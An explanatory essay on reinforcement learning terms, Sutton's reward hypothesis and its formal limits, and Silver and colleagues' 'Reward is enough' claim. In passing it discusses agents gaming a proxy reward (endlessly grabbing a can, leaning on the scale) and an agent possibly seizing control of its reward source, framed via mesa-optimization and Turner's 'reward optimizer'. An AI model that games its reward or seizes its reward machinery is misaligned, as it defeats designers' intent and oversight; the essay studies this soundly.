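# The "reward is enough" hypothesis and whether reward is an agent's goal

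## The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error, using a number called reward that measures how well it is doing. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and chess, robot arms that grip objects, and more recently the language models behind chatbots. It is the subject of two disputes. The first began when Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward suffices to produce intelligence. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and one of them, Richard Sutton, had long held that any goal can be written as a reward to maximise. The second, about safety, is whether a system trained on reward ends up wanting reward, perhaps enough to seize control of whatever provides it. In both disputes, opposing sides often use "agent" and "goal"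 to mean different things.

### A robot, a can and a bin

Suppose a small robot drives along a corridor of five squares. It starts on square 1, an empty can lies on square 3, and a bin with a scale under it stands on square 5. The designer wants a tidy corridor. At every time step the robot moves left, moves right, grabs, or lets go. When the scale registers a new weight in the bin, the robot receives a reward of 10 and the run ends. It receives −1 when it hits a wall and 0 at every other step.

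The agent is the part that makes decisions, and the environment is everything else. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-maker as the agent, so a robot's wheels, gripper and camera belong to the environment. By the usual convention, the machinery that computes the reward is also outside the agent, even if it sits inside the robot's casing, because reward defines the task and the agent should not be able to change its task at will. This is only a modelling convention, and a real robot might well be able to reach that machinery. Conventions also vary. Murphy's book-length overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has one diagram in which the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with a goal, and then a standard formal model in which the environment sends them.

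At each step the agent receives an observation, here a camera image, and takes an action. The observation may show only part of the situation. If the camera faces forward, a can behind the robot is not in the picture, and the agent must rely on what it saw earlier. Silver and colleagues therefore define the agent as a function of its whole history of observations and actions.

The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. For the toy robot, it could be a short list of instructions, such as "on square 1 with an empty gripper, move right". In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The policy often gives a probability for each action instead of choosing one.

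Reward arrives one step at a time. The return is the total from some moment onwards, and it usually counts later rewards for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, does the weighting:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

If γ is 0.9 and the robot takes the shortest route, its only reward is the 10 on the sixth step, so the return from the start is 0.9⁵ × 10, or 5.90. The table gives the return from each point on the way. Each entry in the last column is that step's reward plus 0.9 times the entry below, so the column is easiest to fill in from the bottom up.

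| Step | Situation | Action | Reward | Return from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square 1, gripper empty | Move right | 0 | 5.90 |
| 2 | Square 2, gripper empty | Move right | 0 | 6.56 |
| 3 | Square 3, over the can | Grab | 0 | 7.29 |
| 4 | Square 3, holding the can | Move right | 0 | 8.10 |
| 5 | Square 4, holding the can | Move right | 0 | 9.00 |
| 6 | Square 5, holding the can | Let go | 10 | 10.00 |

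If the robot first backs into the wall, it collects a −1 and still has the whole route ahead of it, so its return is −1 + 0.9 × 5.90 = 4.31. If it instead dawdles for two steps without hitting the wall, its return is 0.81 × 5.90 = 4.78. Discounting gives faster routes a higher return. With γ at 1, every route that reaches the bin without hitting the wall returns 10, however many steps it takes. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so the can adds nothing to the return from square 1. Murphy suggests reading a discount factor of γ as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends at each step, so 0.9 suits an agent that expects to act for about ten steps.

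### The problem, the algorithm and the trained agent

In everyday talk, people use "the agent" for a problem, a learning algorithm and a trained policy without distinguishing them. The name "reinforcement learning" is similarly ambiguous. Silver and colleagues compare it to "mountain climbing", which can mean the task of getting up a peak, the ropes and pitons, or the pastime.

The reinforcement learning problem is the task that the designer sets. In Silver and colleagues' definition, an instance of it consists of an environment with a reward signal and a cumulative quantity to maximise, such as a discounted sum or an average reward per step. For the robot, these are the corridor, the rule that gives rewards of 10 and −1, and the discounted sum with γ = 0.9. The definition leaves open how to find good behaviour. An engineer could write the policy by hand. She could also run a hundred random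 policies, keep the few with the highest return, vary them a little, and repeat. Either way, she would have solved the reinforcement learning problem without the policy learning anything during its own runs.

The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the policy in response to reward. In a simple one, roughly, the robot starts with a policy that gives all four actions the same probability. Occasionally it drops the can in the bin by chance. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the actions that came before the reward of 10 become a little more probable in the situations where the robot took them. Actions that led straight into a wall become less probable. After enough runs, the robot drives to the can and then to the bin. Researchers call algorithms of this type policy-gradient methods, because they move the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return.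 Such an algorithm can learn only from what the robot has tried, so the robot has to explore. One common method, which suits agents that keep a score for each action, is to take a random action with some small probability and the highest-scoring action the rest of the time.

The trained agent is the policy that training produces. In Murphy's notation, the policy is a function π(z; θ) that takes the agent's internal state z, a summary of the observations so far, and gives an action; θ stands for the parameters. The learning algorithm is a separate function, 𝒜, which takes the old parameters together with the latest state, action and reward, and gives new parameters. Reward is an input to 𝒜 but need not be an input to π. A designer can include it among the observations, however, and Silver and colleagues, who define reward as a special kind of observation, allow for this.

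When training stops, 𝒜 stops running and the policy keeps running with its current parameters. If someone moved the trained robot to an otherwise identical corridor where the bin has no scale, a policy that takes only camera images as input would still have the robot fetch cans, even though it received no reward. In systems that never stop learning, 𝒜 and the policy run side by side but remain separate functions.

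Standard sentences in the field blur the distinction between the learning algorithm and the trained policy. Murphy writes that "the goal of the agent is to choose a policy" so as to maximise expected reward. But a trained policy does not choose a policy, so the "agent" here has to be the learning algorithm, or the algorithm and the policy together. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, collects similar sentences in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) and argues that many specialists believe they are literally true of the trained agent.

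### Value functions and models

A value function estimates the return to come from a given situation. The last column of the table is the true value function for the robot's best policy. Standing on square 4 with a can in the gripper brings no immediate reward but has a value of 9. An agent that has learned such a value for each available action can choose the action with the highest value, as in the method called Q-learning. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old situation part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new situation. If every estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway each time, the first delivery raises the bottom row from 0 to 5. The second delivery raises the row above it to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25, and further deliveries raise the estimates for earlier squares in the same way, back to square 1. Some policy-gradient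 methods also learn a value function, but they use it to make the algorithm's updates less noisy, not to choose actions.

Model-free methods learn how to act directly from experience of reward, and don't give the agent a way to predict what an action will do to the corridor. Model-based methods learn to predict the situation and reward that follow each action, so the agent can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model before acting in the world. A robot that had learned separately how cans, grippers and bins behave could work out the six steps without ever having performed them in sequence. Planning reduces the number of trials needed, which matters when each trial takes time or wears out hardware, though a poor model will give poor plans. Such a planner computes predicted reward whenever it chooses an action, whereas a model-free policy may contain no representation of reward,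 which makes it harder to tell what goal it has, if any.

### Three senses of "goal"

Researchers commonly say that reward defines the agent's goal. That can mean at least three things.

Reward can be the designer's measure of success. Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a mathematical treatment of Sutton's claim, call this "objective goals". The preferences belong to a designer, who may see more than the agent does and who gives the agent a learning signal meant to reflect them. Because the signal may reflect them badly, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models two reward functions, r* for what the designer prefers and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises. In the corridor example, r* is tidiness and r̂ is based on a scale, so a stone would earn reward just as a can would. A proxy can also go wrong when the designer tries to speed up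 learning. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 2 for every grab. A robot standing over the can then has a return of 9.29 if it delivers the can, but 10.53 if it picks the can up and puts it down again forever.

Reward is also, in a different sense, the quantity that the learning algorithm pushes up (strictly, it pushes up the expected return). This is true of the procedure whatever the designer intended. With a reward of 2 for each grab, the algorithm will push towards endless picking up and putting down, though it may not get there. According to Murphy, policy-gradient methods provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. A local optimum is a policy that no small change would improve, and it can be far from the best one.

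Another question is what the trained agent itself aims at. This hardly arises for a policy that amounts to a short list of responses, but it does for a large network that may do some planning of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a trained network that runs its own optimisation process a mesa-optimizer. It distinguishes the base objective, for which training selects the network, from the mesa-objective, which the network uses in its own search. Selection makes the network likely to score well on the base objective during training, but it doesn't make the two objectives the same. The robot might be aiming for a tidy corridor, cans in bins, a heavier reading on the scale, or the reward, and any of these aims would lead it to take the same six steps in the training corridor.

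To tell such aims apart, one has to change the situation. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if, besides earning a lot of reward, it reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. If the robot were a reward optimizer, it would reliably lean on the scale with its gripper rather than drop a can into a bin whose scale is switched off. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without any explicit internal representation of reward. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead distinguishes what the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. Behaviour is easier to observe than aims, but several aims can fit the same behaviour, as the corridor example shows.

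Today's language models fit this vocabulary, but developers first train the network to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and only afterwards adjust it with reward. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026) lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as training data. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward stage with the language model as the agent and its replies as actions. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. It may also come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgements of replies and then use as the environment for the first. The policy does not start by acting at random, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it about rewards and goals, before it receives its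 first reward.

The word "reward" makes two questions easy to confuse. The first is whether pursuing reward is enough for intelligence, so that any agent good enough at obtaining reward in a rich enough environment would have to perceive, plan and use language. The second is whether an agent trained with reward pursues it.

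## The reward hypothesis and the goals a reward can express

Whether maximising reward is enough for intelligence depends partly on which goals a reward can express. Sutton holds that it can express all of them. He posted this idea, "the reward hypothesis", on his website in 2004 and repeated it in the textbook he wrote with Andrew Barto. The computer scientist Michael Littman gave a lecture on it in 2017. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* examines the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...".

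A scalar is a single number, so the agent does not get a separate score for each thing the designer cares about. The cumulative sum is the return, and its expected value is its average over any randomness. The phrase "well thought of" is the imprecise part of the hypothesis. The natural reading is that a suitable reward exists for every goal, which is a much weaker claim than saying that designers can find it.

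John McCarthy (2007), one of the founders of AI, defines intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues combine this definition with the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising some expected sum of reward. If both are right, a system that could solve every reinforcement learning problem could do the computing needed for any goal, so solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient to build AI. They add that it may also be necessary, because a system able to achieve any goal would have to maximise expected reward at least implicitly.

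"Reinforcement learning" here means the problem, so the argument doesn't support one algorithm over another. The argument also concerns a system that can handle any reward in any environment. The 2021 reward-is-enough hypothesis is a different claim, about the abilities an agent needs to maximise a reward.

McCarthy admitted that researchers could not yet characterise in general which kinds of computation they want to call intelligent, and his definition also leaves open what counts as having a goal. Sutton took up the question of goals in a 2016 post, which Andy Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, using the example of whether a thermostat is trying to achieve something. Sutton borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system as having one.

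### Goals as preferences over histories

Sutton's sentence is too informal to prove or refute, so Bowling and colleagues first gave each phrase an exact meaning. They describe an agent's experience as a history, a sequence of observations, each followed by an action. A goal is a preference relation over histories. Given any two, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. Since actions can have uncertain results, the relation also ranks gambles, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another.

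The goal does not include the environment, which only limits which histories can happen. A tidy corridor is the same goal whether the corridor is short or long. A policy running in an environment gives each history of a given length some probability, so it amounts to a gamble over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if its gamble is at least as good at every length from some point onwards. The hypothesis can now be stated as a testable claim that, for every preference relation of this kind, some reward and some discount rank all policies in the same order as the relation does.

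Some preferences cannot be expressed by any reward. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, under which preferences can be represented by assigning a number to each outcome and ranking choices by their expected value.

Completeness means that for any two gambles, a person prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, so someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers the apple to the chocolate. Continuity means that any outcome ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. For this person, there is some probability p at which a banana is exactly as good as a gamble that gives an apple with probability p and chocolate otherwise.

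Two coins with the same odds illustrate independence. Heads on one wins an apple and heads on the other wins a banana, while tails on either wins chocolate. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer to flip the apple coin, whatever the odds, because the coins differ only in the fruit.

If preferences meet all four axioms, each history can be assigned a number, its utility u, so that one gamble is preferred to another exactly when the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, is higher. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

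Under the four axioms, the reward at each step can be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the reward hypothesis holds for every goal that meets the axioms. This result is limited, however, because computing such a reward may require remembering everything that has ever happened, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to do that. Most of reinforcement learning relies on a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

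### Temporal indifference and the bell

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal indifference, to get a Markov reward. Under this axiom, each possible step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, and adding t to the start of any two histories multiplies the difference between their values by γ(t).

The case γ(t) = 1 is the easiest to picture. A fair coin decides whether the agent gets a good history or a bad one, and one of the two has an extra step t at the front. The agent has the same chance of going through t either way, and temporal indifference requires that it not care which history t delays.

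Their theorem is that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ, each depending on a single step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where the empty history has utility 0. The proof is short. In terms of utility, temporal indifference is the equation u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Let A be the history h and let B be the empty history, so that t·B is just the step t on its own. Give the name r(t) to the utility of that single step, and the formula appears. In the other direction, write the formula out for two different histories and subtract, and r(t) cancels, which leaves the axiom. The rewards are unique except for a positive scale factor.

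This is the rule used to fill in the last column of the corridor table, except that the discount may now vary from step to step.

Suppose the goal is for a bell to ring at least once, so a history has utility 1 if it contains a ring and 0 if it does not. Reward can express this goal if each ring has reward r = 1 and discount γ = 0, and every other step has r = 0 and γ = 1. For the history quiet, ring, quiet, ring, the total can be calculated backwards from the end. The last ring is worth 1, and the quiet step before it adds 0 and leaves the total at 1. The earlier ring is worth 1 plus 0 times what follows, which is again 1, and the opening quiet step leaves that unchanged. The total matches the history's utility of 1. The discount of 0 works like the end of an episode, since nothing after the ring counts. A single fixed discount would not work, because rings need 0 and quiet steps need 1.

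If the goal is instead for the bell to ring exactly once, the empty history and a history with two rings both have utility 0. Adding a ring to the front of each produces a history with one ring, which has utility 1, and a history with three rings, which has utility 0. But the formula gives r(ring) + γ(ring) × 0 for both, so no choice of r and γ can give them different utilities.

A reward can express the goal of exactly one ring if each observation includes a counter of the rings so far. With γ equal to 1 at every step, the reward is 1 for a ring when the counter shows 0, −1 for a ring when it shows 1, and 0 otherwise. The rewards then sum to 1 if there is exactly one ring, and to 0 if there are none or more than one. Histories in which the counter skips or runs backwards never happen, so their sums don't matter. This works because each step now includes the one fact about the past that the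 goal depends on.

The same repair works for any goal that meets the first four axioms, provided the observation records enough of the past. Some goals, like this one, need only a small record. Others need more and more memory as the run goes on. In the extreme case, the observation contains the whole history, which makes the hypothesis true but not very useful. Much of the argument about the reward hypothesis is therefore about how much of the past the reward may depend on.

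### Tasks that fall outside Markov rewards

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had approached the question by starting from behaviour. In their thought experiment, a designer, Alice, decides what task she wants done and then translates it into a reward for a learning agent, Bob. The translation is hard in practice, and they quote a remark by Littman and others that it is challenging to put a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork. They ask whether such a translation exists at all.

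They consider three forms for Alice's task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of situations and actions that Bob might go through. All three allow more detail than a choice of best policy. For example, Alice can rank harmless wandering above walking into a fire, even though neither reaches the goal. For each form, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures.

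In one of their counterexamples, Alice wants Bob to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two situations. For example, a robot might alternate between two rooms with a mop and a vacuum cleaner, and Alice wants it to mop one room and vacuum the other, but doesn't mind which is which. Under a Markov reward, an optimal policy takes a best action in every situation it reaches. If both of Alice's acceptable policies are optimal, then mopping and vacuuming must both be best actions in each room. Then mopping both rooms is also optimal, as is vacuuming both, and Alice rejects these policies. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails in a similar way, because Alice cares about consistency between squares and a Markov reward depends on one square at a time.

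The two-room task violates temporal indifference, as defined in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. If the robot mopped the first room, it is better to vacuum the second, and vice versa. Under temporal indifference, a first step can shrink or close the gap between two continuations, but it cannot reverse their order because γ(t) is never negative. Adding memory again fixes the problem, this time with a record of which tool the robot used last.

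Another counterexample is less troubling. Alice accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs from it only in a situation Bob can never reach. No reward can separate the two, but then neither can anything that happens in the world. Bowling and colleagues exclude the case by assumption, since policies that produce the same histories have to rank equally. They also object to starting from policies at all. If the goal is simply a description of how to behave, the agent has nothing left to work out, and McCarthy's definition was about the working out. (David Abel and Will Dabney are authors of both papers, so this is partly a disagreement with their earlier selves.)

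Abel and colleagues give algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists, and otherwise report that none does. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, visits each situation, with later visits discounted. It then searches for a reward that makes the acceptable policies all earn the same amount and beat the others by the widest margin. If the best margin is zero, no reward will work. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the method needs complete knowledge of the environment.

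They ran this on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that typically had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies grew more different from each other. The failures are therefore not limited to hand-made puzzles. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary goals, since people rarely want a random collection of policies.

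Another result is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. If Alice doesn't know which environment Bob will end up in, she may be unable to write a suitable reward.

### Trade-offs, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, looked at goals that engineers have in practice. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks every policy correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. Under the looser standard that a chosen policy only has to be optimal, the limitations nearly disappear, because for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal.

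Skalse and Abate first study goals with several objectives, such as making a self-driving taxi safe, punctual and energy-efficient (an example from Bowling and colleagues). They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights. They note that this resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining individual preferences into group preferences. Several sensible rules for combining objectives are not weighted sums, and a single reward can express these only in degenerate cases.

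| Rule for ranking policies | When a single Markov reward still works |
|---|---|
| Put one objective first and use the next only to break ties | All the objectives rank policies the same way, in exactly opposite ways, or not at all |
| Judge each policy by its worst objective | One objective is never higher than any other, whatever the policy |
| Count how many objectives reach a set threshold | No choice of policy affects whether any threshold is met |
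| Maximise one objective while another stays above a limit | The limit is never in play, no policy can exceed it, or the two objectives agree |

Judging policies by their worst objective can favor a policy that no positively weighted sum of the objectives would favor. Suppose one taxi policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. The third has the best worst score. Now give safety a weight of a and punctuality a weight of b, both positive. The third policy's weighted sum is 4(a + b). The better of the other two has a weighted sum of at least 5(a + b), because the larger of 10a and 10b is at least their average. The third policy therefore never has the highest weighted sum.

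A better memory solves the bell case but not all of these, because some of them break the four older axioms. Putting safety strictly first breaks continuity, because no chance of a crash, however small, is worth an earlier arrival, so there is no break-even point. Limits on an average break independence. Suppose a taxi must earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or more. Shift A earns 1 with a safety score of 0, shift B earns 3 with −1, and shift C earns 0 with +1. A is preferred to B because B violates the limit. Now suppose a coin flip replaces A or B with C half the time. The mixture of A and C earns 0.5 on average with an average safety score of 0.5. The mixture of B and C earns 1.5 with an average safety score of 0, so it is allowed and is preferred. Mixing both shifts with C in the same proportion has reversed the preference, which independence rules out.

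Bowling and colleagues work through a similar example and conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. This protects their theorem but does little to defend Sutton's sentence, since most people would say that a firm with a cap on its average emissions has a goal. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that a limit on an average is an odd thing to want, because it lets the taxi offset reckless shifts with careful ones. A fixed penalty for each dangerous act, which a reward can express, may be closer to what the designer meant.

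Another option is to replace the single number with a reward that has several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some reward of this kind can capture any given set of deterministic policies, including the sets Alice could not express with a single number. Peter Vamplew and other researchers would make such vector rewards the norm. However, Bowling and colleagues note that goals that require them violate at least one of the axioms.

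Risk is a more mixed case. Many people would rather have a certain return of 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model such caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The certain 5 is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no second Markov reward can reproduce this. If two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another, so it cannot be the other's square root or logarithm. The condition on the discount factor excludes little, as practitioners almost always use 0.9 or more. The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those that cannot occur in a given environment. A designer may be able to do better in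 a particular environment, but only by knowing it in detail, and the resulting reward would not carry over to another.

Memory helps here because the square root of the total is still an ordinary utility. If the observation includes the running total, the reward at each step can be the rise in its square root. Memory isn't enough for some other kinds of caution. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. It first receives 0 or 1 by chance and can then choose to receive 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, the best policy is to choose whichever number it didn't get, so that the total is always 1. They trace the difficulty to temporal indifference and propose the usual extra memory. With that memory, a reward can make this policy the best one, but the full ranking also breaks independence. Suppose the penalty is 4 times the variance.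 A certain 1 beats a certain 0, so by independence a coin flip between 1 and 0 should also beat a certain 0. But the flip scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, while the certain 0 scores 0.

Skalse and Abate's last kind of goal is about what the agent could do, whether or not it does it, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A robot that goes through a one-way door has failed at this goal even if it never tries to come back. In any one environment, a designer could penalize the places with no way back, but no single reward works across all environments, and listing those places takes the detailed knowledge that reinforcement learning is meant to do without. Such goals matter for safety because an agent that keeps its options open is less likely to do irreversible damage when its designers have specified the reward badly.

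*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop paper by Skalse and Abate on the same three kinds of task, states its conclusion in its title, but the theorems support a narrower one. Sutton's sentence does not mention Markov rewards, and many of the failures go away once the observation includes more of the past or the designer knows the environment. The goals that break independence or continuity are the real exceptions, and whether they refute the hypothesis depends on whether one counts them as coherent goals. An agent can also learn goals that do not fit a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for problems of all three kinds, so a broader definition of reinforcement learning would include many of these problems.

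### Values without a common scale

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, challenge completeness most strongly, although it looks harmless beside the other axioms. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. It is also not obvious what common measure would apply to everyday options such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. In Chang's comparison with physical objects, a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

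Calling the two options equally good does not solve the problem. If a walk and a breakfast were equal, slightly better coffee would make breakfast the better option. Someone who still cannot choose after the coffee improves was therefore not indifferent. A reward cannot represent that state of mind, since any two returns are either equal or one is larger. The designer has to decide how the options compare, and the agent then acts on a judgment that the designer may not have held.

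An agent has to choose between the options it meets, but this doesn't show that its preferences are complete. A choice made only because the agent had to act is not evidence of a ranking, and the agent might choose differently on another occasion. The economist Robert Aumann criticised the completeness assumption in 1962, and versions of utility theory exist without it.

*Three Dogmas* also raises the Allais paradox against independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice differs from the first only in replacing an 89% chance of $1 million, common to both options, with an 89% chance of nothing. Bowling and colleagues answer this sort of evidence by separating how people behave from how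 their goals are best expressed. That reply is fair if the choices are mistakes, but less convincing if people stand by them after seeing the argument.

Even so, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not want to abandon the reward hypothesis. They would drop the other two dogmas they identify, the field's focus on environments at the expense of agents and its habit of treating learning as something that ends once a solution is found. For the reward hypothesis, they ask only that researchers know what the five axioms rule out and stay open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints or logical formulas. Abel was still teaching the hypothesis in March 2025, when he and Michael Herrmann presented Sutton's sentence alongside the reward-is-enough hypothesis in a lecture at Edinburgh.

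### Whose goal the reward expresses

Bowling and colleagues first prove their theorem for what they call subjective goals, where the preferences belong to the agent and it can compute the reward from its own observations. They then extend the theorem to objective goals, which belong to a designer such as Alice. The mathematics is nearly the same, except that the histories consist of the designer's observations.

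Suppose that, in the example of the bell that should ring at least once, the robot is deaf but the designer hears everything. The designer applies the discounts before sending the rewards, so the robot only has to add up what it receives. It gets 1 at the first ring and 0 from then on. If the bell should ring exactly once, the designer can also keep the count. The signal then ranks policies correctly even though the robot has no idea what the rewards are for. This doesn't settle whether the robot can learn anything from the signal. Abel and colleagues also leave aside how a reward affects the course of learning, and ask only which policies rank highest in the end.

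Applied to objective goals, the theorem gives the conditions under which a reward suited to the designer's goal exists. It does not describe the network that training produces. Applied to subjective goals, the theorem concerns an agent's own preferences, but it assumes the agent has these preferences. A trained network may not have a complete ranking of histories, or its ranking may violate one of the other axioms. Even if its preferences satisfied all five axioms, the theorem would guarantee only that some reward function describes them, and that function may differ from the one used in training.

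## The 2021 reward-is-enough hypothesis

Silver and colleagues assume much less about reward than Sutton's reward hypothesis does, only that it can express a wide variety of goals. They consider what an agent must be able to do to pursue one of those goals well. They hypothesise that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent in some environment. An ability subserves an aim if it is useful for achieving that aim.

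"Reward is enough" warns in a footnote against confusing its hypothesis with the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be written as a reward. The 2021 hypothesis is about the abilities that arise when an agent pursues any one goal. Either could be true without the other. Perhaps no reward captures a cap on a firm's average emissions, but the 2021 hypothesis needs only some reward whose pursuit requires intelligence. Even if every goal could be written as a reward, pursuing those rewards might not require language or planning.

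Silver and colleagues expect perception and language to appear in an agent that nobody rewards for seeing or speaking, because those abilities help it get reward for something else. This is a much stronger claim than that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding an agent for each object it identifies or each grammatical sentence it produces.

### From rich environments to abilities

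AI researchers have often given each ability its own objective, such as labelling images correctly for perception, parsing sentences for language, and finding the equilibrium of a game for social intelligence. Silver and colleagues think one general objective could replace all of these. They argue that the natural world is too complex for an animal to succeed in without sophisticated abilities, so any behaviour that earns high reward there must show those abilities. They say the environment "demands" these abilities. An environment demands an ability, for a given reward, when no behaviour that lacks the ability earns a high return.

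Their first example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, the opposite of hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember the places. Other animals may steal the nuts, so the squirrel also benefits from bluffing about where it buried them. In their second example, a kitchen robot receives reward for cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. The robot has to recognise dirty utensils when they are cluttered, half hidden or catching the light. It also benefits from language, because it can learn from conversation when to expect a mess, and from social intelligence, which it can use to encourage young children to make less mess.

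This kind of account explains why an agent has an ability. A program trained to tell crocodiles from logs does so because its designers chose that task, whereas an animal does so to avoid being eaten. A single aim also explains how an agent's abilities come to work together, which separate objectives leave unexplained. Silver and colleagues also suggest that differences between species, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees, come from different rewards in different environments.

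### The pebble collector

Silver and colleagues suggest that almost any reward might produce general intelligence. They illustrate this with an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. The agent first has to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it has to find pebble beaches and understand how waves and tides move the stones. To collect more still, it may need to persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent better technology, or build a corporation that collects pebbles.

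In this account, most of the complexity comes from the world and very little from the reward. Silver and colleagues argue that the squirrel would need similar perception and movement if its reward were instead survival time, freedom from pain or reproductive success. They conclude that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward.

With the pebble reward, more skill always brings more reward. If the agent instead received +1 for its first pebble and nothing afterwards, it would have no use for vehicles or a corporation, even though the beach would be just as rich. Silver and colleagues claim that many rewards, though not all, would lead to intelligence, but they give no test for identifying which ones.

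### Knowledge, perception and other agents

For most abilities, Silver and colleagues argue that the usual way of studying the ability leaves something out. For knowledge, they instead explain where it comes from. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn, so it needs innate knowledge. This must come from evolution in animals and from design in machines. Other knowledge must be learned because there are too many possibilities to store in advance. A person might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, farm or hunt, and face locusts or war.

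Researchers usually study perception by training a network on labelled examples and counting its errors. The harm from an animal's error depends on the situation, since mistaking a crocodile for a log is worse while swimming than while walking. Animals also act in order to perceive, as when someone feels around in a pocket or hits a nut with a rock to see whether it breaks. Looking takes time and energy too, as when an animal turns its head to check for predators. Reward accounts for all of this, unlike a fixed set of labelled photographs.

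Researchers often study social intelligence through equilibria, combinations of strategies in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Silver and colleagues instead treat the other players as part of one agent's environment, which can lead to better results than equilibrium play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, an agent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. If the opponent can adapt, maximising reward gives the agent a reason to become less predictable.

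Generalisation usually means applying what a system has learned from one data set or environment to another, such as from photographs to paintings. In a single rich environment, new situations arise without a switch to a different data set or environment. For example, an animal that eats fruit may come to a new tree every day, and may also be injured or face a drought.

Imitation in AI often means copying a teacher's recorded actions. A baby watching its mother has no such record, so it has to work out how her body corresponds to its own, and it may copy her choice of food instead of her muscle movements. The example also shows that Silver and colleagues think an agent can learn from other agents in its environment as well as from its own rewards.

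### Language

Language is a harder case for the hypothesis because by 2021 networks trained to predict text rather than maximise reward had already made progress on grammar, summarising and dialogue. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this but think that prediction alone may not produce the full range of linguistic ability.

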